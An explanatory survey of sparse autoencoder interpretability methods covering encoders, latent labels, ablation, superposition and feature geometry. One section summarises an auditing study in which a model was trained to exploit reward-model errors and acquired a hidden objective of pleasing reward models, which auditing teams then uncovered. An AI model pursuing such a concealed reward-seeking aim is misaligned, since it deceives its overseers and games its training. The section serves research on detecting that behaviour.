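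O'Neill and colleagues tested several encoders on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer matched the true strengths nearly 10 percent better than a standard SAE encoder, and searching for each code individually did best. They also trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small. The encoder with a hidden layer used slightly fewer active latents (31 against 36) and still reconstructed the activations better. A language model's descriptions of its latents were also better at predicting when they would be active, with a median F1 score of 0.83 against about 0.6. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

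Sparse coding, the method with the most thorough search, also scored only about 0.6 on GPT-2. O'Neill and colleagues think they had not tuned it well, but the result leaves it unclear whether better inference made the other latents easier to describe. They also did not test TopK or JumpReLU encoders. An older worry is that a powerful encoder might compute features that the model itself never uses. They think limiting encoders for this reason is too restrictive, since the activations themselves come from many layers of computation. But if detecting a feature takes an elaborate network, the model's next layer may not be able to detect it easily.

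Because of this gap, the encoder may leave out a latent whose direction belongs in the best code, so a latent's absence on a single prompt is weak evidence that its feature is absent. Searching for better codes takes little compute for a hundred tokens, but the published labels describe when the original encoder activates each latent and may not fit the new codes.

### From thousands of entries to a short list

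With an L0 of 100, a 100-token prompt produces about 10,000 active entries at a single layer, each with a token, a latent and a strength. To get a list for the whole prompt, one has to combine the tokens. The usual choices are the maximum strength, the mean strength and the number of tokens on which the latent is active. They can disagree completely, as three invented latents on a ten-token prompt show:

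| Latent | Activity | Maximum | Mean | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | strength 40 on one token | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| B | strength 8 on five tokens | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| C | strength 4 on every token | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The maximum ranks A first, the count ranks C first, and the mean gives them the same score. A maximum is good for finding a name or a single suspicious word, but it doesn't show whether the latent was active once or throughout, and it tends to rise with the length of the text. A mean works well for properties of a whole passage, such as its style, but it dilutes brief activations. A count gives a latent that barely passes its threshold the same weight as one at full strength. For studying what the model will do next, it can be better to look only at the last token, from which the model makes its next prediction, than to combine activations across tokens.

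Whichever statistic one uses, some of the top latents will be active on almost any text. A control prompt helps to remove them. It should differ from the original only in the property of interest, so that whatever the two share cancels out. Liu and colleagues wrote 450 pairs of prompts, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher", covering 90 topics and five wordings. With a single pair, a latent that stands out might respond only to the word "story".

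Comparing a prompt with a closely matched control still leaves many latents to examine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts an SAE at each layer and compares pairs of inputs, one of which is deliberately altered. About 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example had different strengths on the two inputs. Most of these differences probably don't matter for the behaviour in question, and finding the ones that do requires estimating each latent's effect.

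### Checking the reconstruction on this prompt

A published FVU is an average over many texts, and the SAE may do much worse on a particular prompt. Computing the error for each token, again as a share of the activation vector's squared distance from the mean, shows whether it does. Dividing by the vector's squared length instead can make the error look too small, because a few huge coordinates that are the same on every token add to the length and are easy to reconstruct.

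Some of the variation in error is predictable. In Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error is close to zero at the very start of a text and rises quickly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it then keeps rising more slowly. The SAEs damaged the model's predictions least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because they were trained mostly on English. The features an SAE extracts from a French legal question therefore deserve more suspicion than those it extracts from an English arithmetic problem. Running the SAEs in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision made a negligible difference, so rounding errors are not a concern.

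The check matters especially when the SAE comes from a base model and the prompt goes to its chat version. Lieberum and colleagues tested this on 1,024 answers from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base model's SAEs increased the prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did, but their FVU was noticeably worse. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training mostly re-weights existing features and adds a few new ones with little influence on next-token prediction. If so, a base SAE will find most of what is active on a chat prompt and miss some of what is specific to conversation. The comparison was also an easy test for the base model's SAEs, because the chat model's SAEs were trained on ordinary documents with chat markers around them, so neither set had learned from real conversations.

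A more direct check is to replace the activation vector with the reconstruction and see whether the model behaves the same way on the prompt. If it doesn't, the active latents cannot fully explain the behaviour, and part of the explanation lies in the reconstruction error.

### Where the labels come from

So far the list contains only numbers, such as "latent 3031". Most people look these up on Neuronpedia, a public website with example texts and a short description for each latent. Language models write most of the descriptions because there are millions of latents, too many to describe by hand.

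Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a widely used version of this process in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then marked the active tokens in 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each and asked the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, what the excerpts had in common. This cost about $200 per million latents.

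They gave each label to a second model, the scorer, and measured how well the label predicted the latent's activity. Their main tests were:

- **Detection.** The scorer decides whether a whole passage activates the latent.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.
- **Simulation.** This older test asks the scorer to predict the latent's strength on every token. It costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing.

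A label that names the right words but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels. The ratings correlated best with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

The published labels for one randomly chosen sentence vary widely in quality. The label for a latent active on the word "her" describes feminine pronouns and nouns, and has a detection score of 0.95. The label for another latent active on the same sentence covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts. That description fits a large part of the English language, and its detection score is 0.68.

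Labels written only from the strongest activations can be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. They are short and specific, but Paulo and colleagues found that they fail to describe the rest of the range, particularly the weak activations. The usual tests missed this because they also relied on strong examples. A prompt usually activates a latent less strongly than those examples do, so the label may describe texts quite unlike the prompt. For instance, a moderate activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet may mean that the text is about another bridge. Sampling examples from the whole range can instead produce a label too broad to be informative. The best safeguard is to read example texts that activate the latent about as strongly as the prompt does.

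*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives its explainer ten documents that activate the latent and, for contrast, ten that don't. It also instructs the explainer to consider the words before the marked tokens, which should help with latents that respond to a context but happen to be active on a full stop.

A label with a respectable detection or fuzzing score can help explain an activation already observed and still be almost useless for predicting where the latent will be active next. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports typical scores for its SAEs, with median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. These tests often use equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, whereas Paulo and colleagues put the activating share in real text below 0.01 percent. Suppose a label is right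 75 percent of the time on both kinds of passage and the latent is active in one passage out of 10,000. Then of every 10,000 passages that seem to fit the label, only about three activate the latent.

Some latents have poor labels because the explainer considered only the text that activates them, and not their effect on what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of just 0.6. The texts that activate it have no simple theme, but boosting it makes the model write words connected with reputation. They therefore added a test that scores a label by how well it describes what a model writes when the latent is boosted. Labels based on effects did slightly better, on average, for latents whose ordinary labels scored badly.

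### Removing a latent and keeping the error

A latent can be active, stand out against the control and have a sensible label without affecting the model's answer. To find out whether it does, one can remove its contribution and run the rest of the model. For a set S of latents, the edited activation vector is

h̃ = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents i in S

where zᵢ is the latent's strength and dᵢ its decoder direction. The formula starts from the original vector h, not the reconstruction ĥ, so everything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. Zeroing the latents and passing on the edited reconstruction would remove the error as well, and one could not tell which of the two changes had altered the output.

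The result of an ablation still depends on the code. In the earlier example, if the code for (3, 4) uses only the third direction, removing the third latent leaves (0, 0). If the code uses the other two directions, the third latent is already off, and removing it changes nothing. An ablation therefore tests the contribution that a particular SAE assigned to a latent, and another SAE might have divided the same vector differently.

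Testing thousands of latents one at a time is slow. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, estimate all the effects at once. They choose a number m that captures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", and a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The effect of changing latent i to its strength on the other prompt is then approximately

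(∂m/∂zᵢ)(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

where zᵢ′ is that other strength. Two runs of the model and one backward pass give this number for every latent. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so in their experiments they added up gradients from ten points between the two prompts, which is slower and more accurate.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" treats the error terms as parts of the model, alongside the latents. In its SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small model, the errors made up between 1 and 15 percent of the variance. Removing only a few of the most important components destroyed the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, even with all the errors left in place. Removing the errors from the residual stream also severely disrupted the model. So the latents were necessary for the task, but they did not contain everything the model needed.

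Any ablation needs a comparison, because removing almost anything does some harm. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares its chosen latents with random sets of the same size. This common control is fairly weak because, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 100, a random latent is active on only about 0.6 percent of tokens on average, so removing it usually changes nothing. Random latents that are about as active as the chosen ones would be a stronger control.

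Marks and colleagues also used ablation to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses in data where gender predicted profession perfectly, so it could succeed by detecting gender. A person then went through the latents that influenced its decisions and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 62 to 88.5 percent, and its answers matched gender 54 percent of the time, down from 87. Retraining it after the removal raised its accuracy to 93 percent. The result is unusually convincing because the right answer was known in advance. But gender is easy to recognise in a list of latents, and an unwanted cue that no one has a word for would be harder to spot.

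### Looking for a hidden objective

People investigating a real model may not know what they are looking for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, staged this situation as a game. The researchers first taught a language model about errors in reward models, the networks that grade a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that training had never rewarded, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

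Four teams who knew nothing of this looked for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three of them found the hidden objective, using a mixture of SAE features, behavioural tests and searches through the training data. The fourth team did not find it, and had no access to the model's internals or training data.

An SAE suits this kind of search because nobody has to name the suspicious property beforehand. Researchers can list the latents active on an odd answer and look for labels that seem out of place. But the teams combined several methods, so we can't tell from their success how much the SAE contributed. The researchers had also planted the objective by training the model on text about it, which makes a recognisable latent more likely than if the objective had arisen without being described in the training text.

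### The latents behind storytelling

Liu and colleagues applied the same steps to thousands of passages to find out whether language models have latents for "narrativity", the degree to which a text reads like a story. Three language models rated 13,530 passages in 18 genres, from fairy tales to legal contracts, on how far each one follows a character, presents a sequence of events and builds a world. The researchers then ran the passages through GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE at every layer, and averaged each latent's strength over the tokens of each passage.

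Liu and colleagues kept the latents whose average strength had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. This left 695 latents in GPT-2, 2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than 1 percent of the total in each model. They tested these latents on 394 other passages that people had rated. Removing the latents, while leaving the reconstruction error in place, increased the models' loss more on story-like passages. The correlation between narrativity and the increase in loss was at least 0.83 in all three models, and close to zero when they removed random latents instead.

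Removing the latents lowered the score for characters in Gemma's writing by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.36 for removing random latents. In Llama, the drops were 1.53 and 0.06. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about someone swerving to avoid a car and falling off. Without the latents most closely tied to characters, it wrote repair instructions instead.

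Removing the latents might also make the stories worse by damaging the model's writing in general. It did make Gemma produce more repetitive or nearly empty texts, 12.7 percent against 2.1 percent normally, but excluding those texts barely changed the scores. In English, removing the latents lowered accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random latents did in Gemma, and by 6.4 points more in Llama. On a test of elementary science, neither model did significantly worse than with random latents removed. The random sets are again a lenient comparison, since a latent must be active in many passages to reach a correlation of 0.5. That could account for some of the additional drop in accuracy, but it doesn't easily explain why the harm falls mainly on stories.

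The labels were a poor guide to these latents. One Gemma latent has a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, but its label is about punctuation and sentence endings, so a search of the labels for "story" would have missed it. The label may still be accurate. Averaging over tokens gives a latent for full stops a higher score in passages with many short sentences, and stories may have more of those. Liu and colleagues accept that their findings partly reflect surface cues like these.

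The latents also did not divide neatly into characters, events and worlds. Liu and colleagues assigned each latent to the dimension it correlated with most, then removed the three groups separately. Removing Llama's character latents lowered the events score by 2.02 points, more than the 1.59 points from removing its event latents, although the two groups were almost the same size. Removing the world-building latents had no specific effect on world-building in either model. Liu and colleagues therefore limit their causal claims to the sets they removed rather than individual latents.

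## How features share a space with fewer dimensions than features

At most 2,304 directions can be at right angles to one another in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, but even a small SAE dictionary for it contains 16,384 directions. If the model represents anything like that many features, their directions have to overlap. In **superposition**, a model represents more features than the space has dimensions, using directions that overlap. **Interference** occurs when an active feature changes the reading for another feature whose direction overlaps with its own, as when "happy" raised the reading for "cat" from 3 to 4.2 in the earlier example.

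Superposition is the usual reason for giving an SAE more latents than the activations have dimensions. The standard theory of superposition, from 2022, implies that feature directions should mostly be as far apart as possible. The directions SAEs find are less evenly spread than this, and researchers disagree about what the theory is missing.

### Three features in a plane

Take three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

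a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

When three feature directions are evenly spaced in a plane, the cosine between any two of them is −0.5. The readout for each feature is the dot product of its direction with the activation vector, or zero if that product is negative, as in a ReLU.

When only feature a is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). The three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. The read-out is exact, and it would also be exact at any other strength or if only one of the other two features were active.

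When a and b are both active at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The read-out identifies the correct two features but gives each of them half its true strength. Unequal strengths can cause a larger error. With a at 3 and b at 1, the dot products for a and b are 2.5 and −0.5, so the read-out misses b. If all three features are active at the same strength, their directions add up to zero and the read-out detects none of them.

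This arrangement works better the less often features are active together. If three features are each active 5 percent of the time, independently of one another, only about 5 percent of the vectors with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the share is 57 percent.

### What small networks learn

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues let small networks find their own arrangements. They generated lists of artificial feature strengths, z. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A network had to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

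h = Az

ẑ = ReLU(Aᵀh + b)

The columns of A are the feature directions. The second line is the read-out from the plane example, with a learned bias for each feature. The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's assigned importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

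To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into a benefit from storing more features and a cost from interference. Suppose feature i is the only one active, at strength 1. Leaving out importance, the cost is a sum over all the other features j:

without the ReLU: Σ (aᵢ·aⱼ)²

with the ReLU: Σ ReLU(aᵢ·aⱼ + bⱼ)²

Negative dot products add nothing to the second sum, so opposite pairs and triangles incur no penalty as long as features occur one at a time. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and the network learns a slightly negative bias to cancel the resulting interference. With equally important features and no bias, finding the best arrangement becomes a version of the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons confined to a sphere settle as they repel one another.

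In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The features tended to form small shapes, each occupying a few dimensions at right angles to the others, so that a feature interfered only with members of its own shape. The researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖² / Σ (âᵢ·aⱼ)²

where âᵢ is aᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i. For the triangle this gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two-thirds. Over a range of sparsity levels, the values clustered at a few fractions:

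| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues thought some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their toy model. The shapes also depend on the features being interchangeable. When the researchers made the feature at one corner of a pentagon rarer than the others, its neighbours moved towards it. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two opposite pairs and left out the rare feature.

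The general argument has had more influence than the shapes. A language model has far more properties to represent than dimensions. Any one token involves only a few of these properties, and which ones occur together is close to random. Interference between them is then just noise, so training should reduce it by spreading their directions apart. There is plenty of room for this because the number of directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below a small limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still gives much the same explanation, that superposition works when features are sparse and the model can tolerate some interference. It adds that superposition suits rare features best, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

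### How many features can be active at once

How sparse do the features have to be? A classical theorem about sparse signals gives a guarantee. Let μ be the largest cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, ignoring its sign. Any combination of k active directions is recoverable from the vector if

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

The reason is easiest to see when all k active features have strength 1. Reading along an active direction gives 1 plus interference from the other k − 1 features, which is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ in total. Reading along an inactive direction gives at most kμ. The active directions always score higher if 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which is the condition above. When the strengths differ, the same condition ensures that matching pursuit, the search that subtracts one direction at a time, never picks an inactive direction. For the triangle, μ is 0.5, so the guarantee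 covers only k = 1, which agrees with the example.

For a dictionary of n directions in m dimensions, μ cannot be arbitrarily small. Put all the cosines in an n-by-n table. The squares of its entries must add up to at least n²/m, and the diagonal, where each direction meets itself, contributes only n. The remaining entries therefore have an average square of at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

and the largest cosine is at least the square root of this. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, that is about 0.019. Even if an arrangement reached this limit, the guarantee would stop at k = 26, well short of the 100 active latents in a typical code.

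The guarantee is much weaker for realistic dictionaries. Among 16,384 random directions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.12, so the guarantee holds only up to k = 4. A single pair of latents with a cosine of 0.6 lowers that limit to k = 1 for the whole dictionary, even though most codes don't involve that pair.

The theorem describes the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as possible and shifts the reading toward an error. Overlaps between random directions have random signs and largely cancel. Suppose 26 of the 16,384 random directions are active at strength 1. The reading along an inactive direction is a sum of 26 cosines with a standard deviation of √26/48, or about 0.11. Readings along active directions vary by about the same amount around 1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups without error on all but about one vector in 50, even though the guarantee ends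 at k = 4.

With 100 active features, the standard deviation rises to 0.21, and about 130 inactive directions pass the threshold, which is more than the number of active ones. A search that considers all the directions together can still recover the active features. For random directions, a result from compressed sensing implies that this takes roughly 1,150 dimensions, half of what Gemma has. But neither the next layer of a language model nor an SAE's one-pass encoder can run such a search. A model could do better than random directions, for instance by learning read-out vectors that avoid the worst overlaps.

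These averages also rely on the assumption that whether two features overlap is unrelated to whether they are active together. If overlapping features tend to be active together, their interference no longer cancels.

### Features that occur together

Real features are often correlated. For example, a passage that mentions guitars is more likely than most to mention drums. Elhage and colleagues tested a simple version of this in their toy models, using pairs of features that were always active together but varied independently in strength. When there was enough room, the networks put the two features at right angles. With less room, they put them side by side, and when space was tighter still, they merged them into a single direction, (a + b)/√2. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions.

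*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by Lucas Prieto and colleagues at Imperial College London, makes a much stronger case that overlap can help. The researchers kept Elhage and colleagues' network but replaced the artificial features with words from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out function words, and divided the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each block became a bag of words, a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which words appeared in it. The correlations between words are realistic, and, unlike in a language model, the true features are known.

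The network's reading for word i is

ẑᵢ = ReLU(‖aᵢ‖² zᵢ + Σ (aᵢ·aⱼ) zⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum covers the other words j and is the interference. In the standard account this term is noise for the ReLU and the bias to remove. Suppose, though, that two words always appear together and share a single dimension, each with a direction of length 0.71. When both appear, the stored value is 1.41 and each word reads as 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which is correct. Half of that reading comes from the word itself and half from its partner. This is **constructive interference**: the second word supplies what the first one lacks, whereas in the triangle it took half the strength away.

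Constructive interference also allows smaller weights. To recover each word on its own while filtering out the others, a network needs directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of words it stores. The best linear reconstruction keeps the m dimensions in which the data vary most, and its squared lengths add up to exactly m, however many words share those dimensions. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total is 200 instead of up to 10,000. Weight decay, a common part of training that penalises large weights, therefore favours this reconstruction, which works well only if the data vary mostly in a few dimensions, as word counts tend to. In Elhage and colleagues' pairs, the two features' strengths varied independently, so merging them lost information.

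Prieto and colleagues saw both strategies in a small test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features' directions in a circle that matched the correlations. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, each feature had its own dimension and the directions no longer formed a circle.

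The months also formed a circle in the Wikipedia network, which had 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words. January appears with December and February more often than with August, so plotting the twelve words by co-occurrence alone gives a circle, which the learned directions reproduced. No two months' directions were at right angles, yet a read-out without a ReLU recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 (R² is the share of variance explained, and 1 is perfect). The direction for "December" also overlapped with the one for "Christmas", which helped to reconstruct "Christmas" in blocks that contained both. When all twelve months appeared, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so a list of months did not produce a false reading of "Christmas".

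The network can depend heavily on other words to reconstruct a rare one such as "Beatles". When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In real text its R² was above 0.5, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test blocks containing the word. Related words raised the reading for "Beatles", and a negative bias kept it at zero when those words appeared without it. The network may therefore miss the word in an unusual context.

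Prieto and colleagues then asked how many words could be recovered only with the ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear read-out recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. They call this linear superposition. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear read-out. More than half of the vocabulary falls into neither group, presumably because the network reconstructed those words too poorly.

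These counts give only limited support to the new account. Most of the words the network recovered still needed the nonlinear filtering that the 2022 theory describes, and the older theory would also predict that the 522 frequent words get nearly a dimension each. The definition of superposition includes any nonzero overlap, so a word whose direction barely overlaps with the others can count as in linear superposition. The case for constructive interference therefore rests mainly on words such as "Beatles", for which the researchers directly measured the effect of the surrounding words.

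Their results also show that the directions for words can cluster by meaning even when the network reconstructs those words poorly, which makes clustering weaker evidence that the network represents each word accurately. In the network with 200 dimensions, words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups within a larger group of scientific words, though the network reconstructed many of them badly. Even words with an R² below 0.3 clustered by meaning.

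### Mendel's objection to the superposition hypothesis

In June 2024, before the bag-of-words experiments, Jake Mendel argued that the superposition hypothesis leaves out something more basic, the positions of the feature directions. His Apollo Research post, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, assumes that SAEs reconstruct activations perfectly, that every latent has a single clear meaning, and that descriptions of the latents predict when each one will be active. Suppose someone used those descriptions to build a substitute activation space, with the same features active on the same texts but placed along any set of nearly orthogonal directions. If superposition were the whole explanation, the substitute should be as good as the original. Mendel thinks it would contain less information and be less useful to the model because it discards the original positions.

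Mendel's evidence is that SAE directions have structure that the descriptions leave out. The days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, two-dimensional maps of the directions show groups of related features, and larger dictionaries split a latent into several related ones. Publishing the decoder matrix would specify every position, but Mendel doesn't count that as an explanation, just as he wouldn't count publishing the model's weights as one. He sketches three possible outcomes: a collection of separate explanations for separate cases, an additional theory of where features go, or a new theory that replaces superposition. He gives the last a substantial probability. For example, if sentences with similar meanings lay close together in the activation space, a sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats. An SAE might then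 learn "blue" and "boats" as directions even though the model computes with the distances between sentences.

The bag-of-words results answer part of this. In Prieto and colleagues' network, the positions of features matter, as Mendel said, because the network probably couldn't recover "Beatles" if its direction were random. But the positions result from which words occur together and from the pressure to save space, and the network still stores more features than it has dimensions. These results count against the assumption that interference is only noise, but not against the rest of the superposition hypothesis.

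Mendel had anticipated this kind of answer and allowed for a more sophisticated version of the hypothesis that also specifies the correlations between features. In the comments under the post, a reviewer objected that this concedes the whole argument, because a full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves. That is true of the cosines between directions, which fix the whole arrangement except for a rotation, so listing them explains nothing. But co-occurrence counts come from the text and exist before any training, so predicting the cosines from them does explain the arrangement, though possibly in an unwieldy way. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and Mendel doubted that he could claim to understand a table of that size.

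It is also uncertain how well the explanation applies to language models. The network compresses a whole block of text into one vector, and January and February often appear in the same block. In a language model, each activation vector belongs to one token, which names at most one month, although the vector also carries information about the context. Prieto and colleagues found the clusters and the circle of months in a small transformer, but they had trained it to report, at every position, all the words that had appeared so far. This training also made it store a whole passage in one vector. They also accept that some circles, such as those in networks trained on modular addition, appear without any correlations in the data and need a different explanation.

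Researchers disagree about how much of this structure real models contain. Mendel suspects that the known circles are only the structures that people find easiest to see. One of the researchers who discovered the circles replied that, among about 2,000 groups of SAE latents from the language model Mistral 7B, only the days and the months looked clearly interesting. The researcher acknowledged that the plots may have missed other shapes, but also reported that grouping latents by how often they were active together, instead of by cosine, had not turned up interesting groups. If co-occurrence shapes the geometry in the way the bag-of-words network suggests, one might expect grouping by co-occurrence to work at least as well as grouping by cosine, although the relevant co-occurrence may be within passages rather than on single tokens.

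### Overlap between latents that are active together

The cosine between two directions shows how much their features could interfere. Whether they do depends on how often both are active and how strongly. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine the three in a measure they call **effective interference**:

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here ρ is the cosine between the decoder directions of latents i and j, π is the share of tokens on which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those tokens. Two latents with a cosine of 0.6 have no effective interference if they are never active together. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 that is active together on one token in 10,000, with an average product of 100, has an effective interference of 0.005. A pair with a cosine of 0.05 has the same effective interference if it is active together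 on one token in 100, with an average product of 10.

The measure comes from the squared length of the reconstruction. With "cat" at strength 3, "happy" at strength 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the squared length is

3² + 2² + 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.6 = 20.2

The last term contributes 7.2, so about 36 percent of the total comes from the overlap. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive term constructive and a negative one destructive. These labels describe how the parts combine, and a constructive term does not necessarily make the reconstruction more accurate.

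They trained four kinds of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 16,384 latents and about 40 active per token. In the most restricted version, each latent had to use one vector of length 1 for both reading and writing, with no bias. Its measured strength is then correct only if the interference from the other active latents adds up to zero. Training therefore pushed latents that were often active together towards right angles. Effective interference fell from an early peak even though overlap across the whole dictionary increased during training.

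The pattern changed when the SAEs were less constrained. A bias can subtract the average interference, and changing the length of the encoder vector can compensate for it. Separate encoder and decoder weights let a latent avoid most of the interference, as reading with (1, −0.75) did for "cat". With separate weights, latents that were often and strongly active together tended to have positive cosines with each other. Constructive and destructive terms together amounted to 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's squared length, and 15 to 25 percent remained after they partly cancelled.

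This resembles the constructive interference in the bag-of-words network, but it is evidence about SAEs more than about Pythia. The language model was the same throughout, and the cosines between co-active latents changed because the SAE's design changed. A positive cosine between two such latents therefore doesn't establish that the model placed two features close together. Costa and Tolooshams say they measure interactions between learned latents, while Prieto and colleagues study features known in advance. Costa and Tolooshams's theory is also narrower than their experiments, since their proof that training pushes latents towards right angles covers only two active latents and one small training step.

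Two features that are never active together don't interfere in practice, but their overlap still affects how one reads the model's weights. A later unit that responds to "cat" will also appear to have a small connection to every feature whose direction overlaps with "cat", even when that connection has no purpose. On a single prompt, most of those features are inactive, so the spurious connections do nothing. But they make it harder to describe the model's computation in general from the weights alone. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard them as a central obstacle to such descriptions. Avoiding them was their main reason for working with attribution graphs, which trace the influences between features on one prompt at a time.

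## When two features count as close

Costa and Tolooshams multiply cosine similarity by co-activation because two latents can score high on one and low on the other. The similarity of their effects on the model's output may not match either measure. Calling two features close therefore means little without specifying the measure.

### Three measures of closeness

The simplest measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of the two features' decoder directions, cos(i, j). It depends only on the SAE's weights, so one can compute it for every pair of latents without running any text through the model.

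Co-activation requires text. Take N tokens and count those on which both latents are active (n₁₁), only latent i is (n₁₀), only latent j is (n₀₁) and neither is (n₀₀). If nᵢ and nⱼ are the total counts for each latent, the **phi coefficient** is

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(nᵢ(N − nᵢ) nⱼ(N − nⱼ))

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two lists of ones and zeros, which here record whether each latent is active on each token. It is 1 if the latents are active on exactly the same tokens, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if every token activates exactly one of them. It doesn't reflect how strongly the latents are active. It also can't distinguish a direct link between two latents from a link that each has to a third. Ising couplings, which come from statistical physics, are meant to make that distinction.

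Similarity of effect requires an intervention. Suppose one removes latent i on a prompt c and records the change in the model's logits, the scores it gives to every entry in its vocabulary:

Δᵢ(c) = logits without latent i − logits with latent i

Averaging this over the prompts where latent i is active gives one vector per latent. The cosine between two of these vectors measures the degree to which the two latents push the model towards the same next tokens.

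Latents for two weekdays show how cosine and co-activation can disagree. If the days of the week lie evenly on a circle, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, and their cosine within the plane of the circle is 0.62. But a token names at most one day. Suppose each latent is active on 100 tokens out of a million and they are never active together. Then

φ = −(100 × 100) / (100 × 999,900) = −0.0001

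which is practically zero. Two unrelated latents this rare would also almost never coincide, so phi on single tokens can't tell "Monday" and "Tuesday" from "Monday" and "giraffe".

Counting passages instead of tokens changes the measured co-activation. A million tokens make about 3,900 blocks of 256. If two weekday latents are each active in 80 blocks and share 40 of them, phi is 0.49. Any report of co-activation therefore has to give the length of text over which it was counted. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes a related case, in which a representation follows a curved shape and no single latent covers all of it. Latents for different stretches of the curve are related, but they may rarely be active on the same token.

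Latents can also be active in the same passages without having similar directions. A latent for indented lines and a latent for the word "return" are both active in most passages of code, but their directions can be at right angles in a model with enough dimensions, as the directions of correlated pairs were in the small networks in the previous section.

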